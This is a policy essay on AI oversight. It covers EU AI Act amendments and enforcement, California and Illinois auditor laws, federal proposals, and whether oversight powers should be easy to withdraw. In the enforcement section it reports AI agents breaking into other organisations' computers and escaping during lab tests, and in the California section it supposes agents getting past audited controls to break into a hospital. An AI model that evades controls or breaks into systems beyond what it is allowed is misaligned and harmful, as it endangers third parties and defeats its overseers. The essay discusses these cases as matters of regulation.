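The EU has already amended the AI Act once, and it took only about eight months. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

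The amendments delayed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in products, by 12 or 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Lawmakers also had to act before August 2026, when some of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started.

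The same law made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, and gave it the power to inspect premises. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the member states' draft trimmed what the Commission had asked for and placed more restrictions on it. The Commission therefore cannot set its own powers alone, but it began the negotiation and gained powers from it.

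The Commission wanted these amendments, so they do not show that the EU could withdraw the Commission's powers in eight months, or what would happen if Parliament and the Council tried to remove a power that the Commission wanted to keep. The amendments also delayed duties that had not yet begun, so no inspector lost a job and no company had to undo anything.

The Commission can also now limit specific AI Act requirements through secondary legislation, instead of a full amendment, where other EU product laws already give equivalent protection.

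### Enforcement since August

The Commission has so far used the mildest of its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

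In October the press reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covered such incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company could challenge that reading in court. If the company won, the Commission would keep its powers but could not use them against incidents like these.

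On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and in those cases a legal right to request information from them is of little use.

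Virkkunen also said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. Late that month, campaigners and researchers were still urging the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and market withdrawals (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for active enforcement, had warned in July that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

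Nearly four months without a fine is weak evidence of timidity. Christoph notes that when the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened formal cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. The Commission also says it prefers to talk informally with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It would be more worrying if the Commission had opened no formal case by mid-2027.

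Pressure from President Trump cannot repeal the AI Act, but it could make the Commission reluctant to use it, regardless of the evidence. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price".

If the Commission lost its powers, no other body could easily take over. National authorities already supervise other AI systems, but many countries were slow to set theirs up. The Commission's own capacity is also modest. The AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Sixty independent experts advise the Office (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).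 The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on what developers tell it.

### California's designated auditors

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, delegates much less. It lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the designation criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no date for the first designation.

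Developers do not have to hire an auditor, designated or not, to release a model in California. They may still want an audit because, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider one that followed the state's standards, although the audit does not settle the case.

The developer pays the auditor "reasonable market rates", and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. This rules out the crudest form of bribery but does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. Issuers' fees caused the same problem in credit ratings. Anthropic has suggested using government money or a fund that several developers pay into, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. With a common fund, an auditor could criticise one developer without losing its income, as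 long as the developers did not also choose who received the money.

Suppose a developer pays a designated auditor to assess the controls on its AI agents, and the auditor reports that the controls are adequate. Four months later, the agents get past the controls through a serious fault that the auditor missed, and break into a hospital's computers. The state might then withdraw the auditor's designation. In its procedures, the agency must consider six grounds for suspending or ending a designation.

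| Ground | Would it apply here? |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow appropriate standards | Only if the standards required a check that the auditor skipped |
| Material misrepresentation in its application, reports or disclosures | Only if the auditor described its work falsely |
| A conflict of interest that impairs independence | Only if the developer's money or influence compromised the auditor |
| Inadequate documentation | Only if the auditor kept poor records |
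| Conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question | Possibly, if a competent auditor would have found the fault |
| Lapses in cybersecurity | Only if the auditor's own security was poor |

Missing a serious fault is therefore not a ground in itself. This is sensible, because even a good auditor will miss some faults, but it leaves the agency to decide what a competent auditor would have found. The agency could ask other auditors to assess the same controls, but once the break-in was public they would know where to look. A fairer test would have each of them examine a system with faults they had not heard about.

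The auditor's annual report would not help much either. It must summarise the auditor's methods and disclose changes in its governance, funding and application details. It does not have to list faults the auditor missed, and the first report is not due until at least 12 months after designation, so the agency might instead learn about the failure from a newspaper or a lawsuit.

If the agency ended the designation, the auditor would lose an official title, but SB 813 would not stop it from auditing. Its clients could carry on without a replacement, since no one had required them to hire a designated auditor. California can therefore withdraw a designation with little disruption, but the threat of losing one will influence an auditor only if developers, insurers or courts come to value it.

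### Registered auditors and compulsory audits

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the publication that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

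Illinois went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315. The bill requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The state's attorney general and emergency agency may read the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. By July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the California committee.

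These audits check whether a developer has complied with the law, including its duty to write and follow a safety plan. A developer with a weak plan could do well by following it carefully. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Business groups told California's legislature that comprehensive standards for AI audits did not yet exist and that the profession was "virtually non-existent". They were arguing against a bill, but their complaint is plausible for such a new field.

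Compulsory audits are likely to catch more problems than voluntary ones, because the developers with the most to hide can't decline. But compulsory audits can make a bad auditor harder to remove. Suppose 18 developers each need a yearly audit, and five auditors can each complete four. If a regulator suspends one auditor, the other four can complete only 16, and two developers will break the law through no fault of their own. Those developers will complain, and the regulator may give the auditor another chance. In California, where audits are voluntary, no developer would break the law because of a shortage of auditors.

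### Proposals in Congress

The main federal proposals would give the power to different bodies.

| Proposal | Who would do the checking | What the government could do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House, with a sponsor rewriting it |
| Great American AI Act | Auditors licensed by the US testing centre | The centre could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence | Discussion draft |
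| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Deployment would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations | Referred to two House committees |

The Great American AI Act draft resembles California's scheme but makes audits compulsory. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted records. Transformer reports that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The centre could refer problems to the attorney general. Because the centre would issue and revoke the licences, a president who controlled it could favour lenient auditors and drive out strict ones without changing the law.

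The FRONTIER Act also requires audits and incident reports. Its emergency orders could cover models that a company uses only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would avoid some of the doubt over whether the EU's law covers models in testing. But the commerce secretary would first have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, and a reluctant secretary could decline to make that finding.

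Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway, MeriTalk reports.

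GSA's 30-day rule for computer purchases had a similar weakness. Suppose the NSA can complete one review every six days, or ten in the full 60 days. If developers submit 13 models at once, three could go on sale without a completed review. A president who disliked the law could undermine it without a repeal by leaving the review team short of staff. If a missed deadline blocked deployment instead, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a larger team, but an understaffed or hostile agency could then hold up safe models indefinitely.

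Any of the three bills that has not passed by January 2027 must start again in the new Congress, and Trump could veto whatever its Democratic majorities passed. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it in November and might proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

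A federal law that overrode all state rules could end the audit schemes in California and Illinois, even if both legislatures wanted to keep them. Democrats objected to the licensing draft partly because most of them thought its override clause was too broad.

Other proposals would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST or a new agency, so Congress could split over the remedy, as it did over the Reconstruction Finance Corporation.

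### How hard these powers should be to withdraw

Transformer argues that a law setting out the US centre's duties would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre. Lasting powers may also improve oversight, because experts are more likely to join an institution, and auditors to invest in secure laboratories, if they expect their role to last more than one presidential term.

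This argument is harder to apply in the United States, where a durable law written by Democrats in 2027 would give its powers to Trump's appointees until January 2029. Democrats could leave more of the oversight to private auditors or preserve stricter state laws, which would remain in force if a federal agency did nothing. Either choice would protect oversight from the president but make the system more fragmented.

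The argument for making oversight powers easy to withdraw is that AI changes quickly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and had to amend it within two years because the standards were not ready. Its lawyers now have to argue about whether the Act covers agents that escape during tests. A detailed testing law from 2024 might have required the wrong tests. Anthropic said that year that it was not yet obvious which tests would be appropriate, and recommended experimenting first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, under a system modelled on the FAA.

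It is also hard to tell whether a testing system works. Suppose developers would have an average of four serious incidents a year without audits and two with good ones. The chance of having two or fewer incidents in a year would be 68% with good audits and 24% with useless ones. Four years of data would make it much easier to tell which kind the audits were, but developers would have replaced their models several times by then, so most of the evidence would be about systems that few people still used.

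Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. Uncertainty about tests is a good reason to make methods, thresholds and auditors' designations easy to change, but a much weaker reason to make the right of access easy to withdraw, since testers will need to examine models whichever method turns out to be best. SB 813 partly follows this approach. It directs the agency to revise its criteria as the technology develops, but gives auditors no right of access that would outlast a change of method.

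If a testing law lets officials change the testing methods, an official who cannot repeal the law may still be able to lower its standards until every model passes, and outsiders might not notice if the results are secret. Publishing each change of method, with the reasons for it, would not prevent this, but it would make it easier to tell a deliberate weakening from an honest correction.
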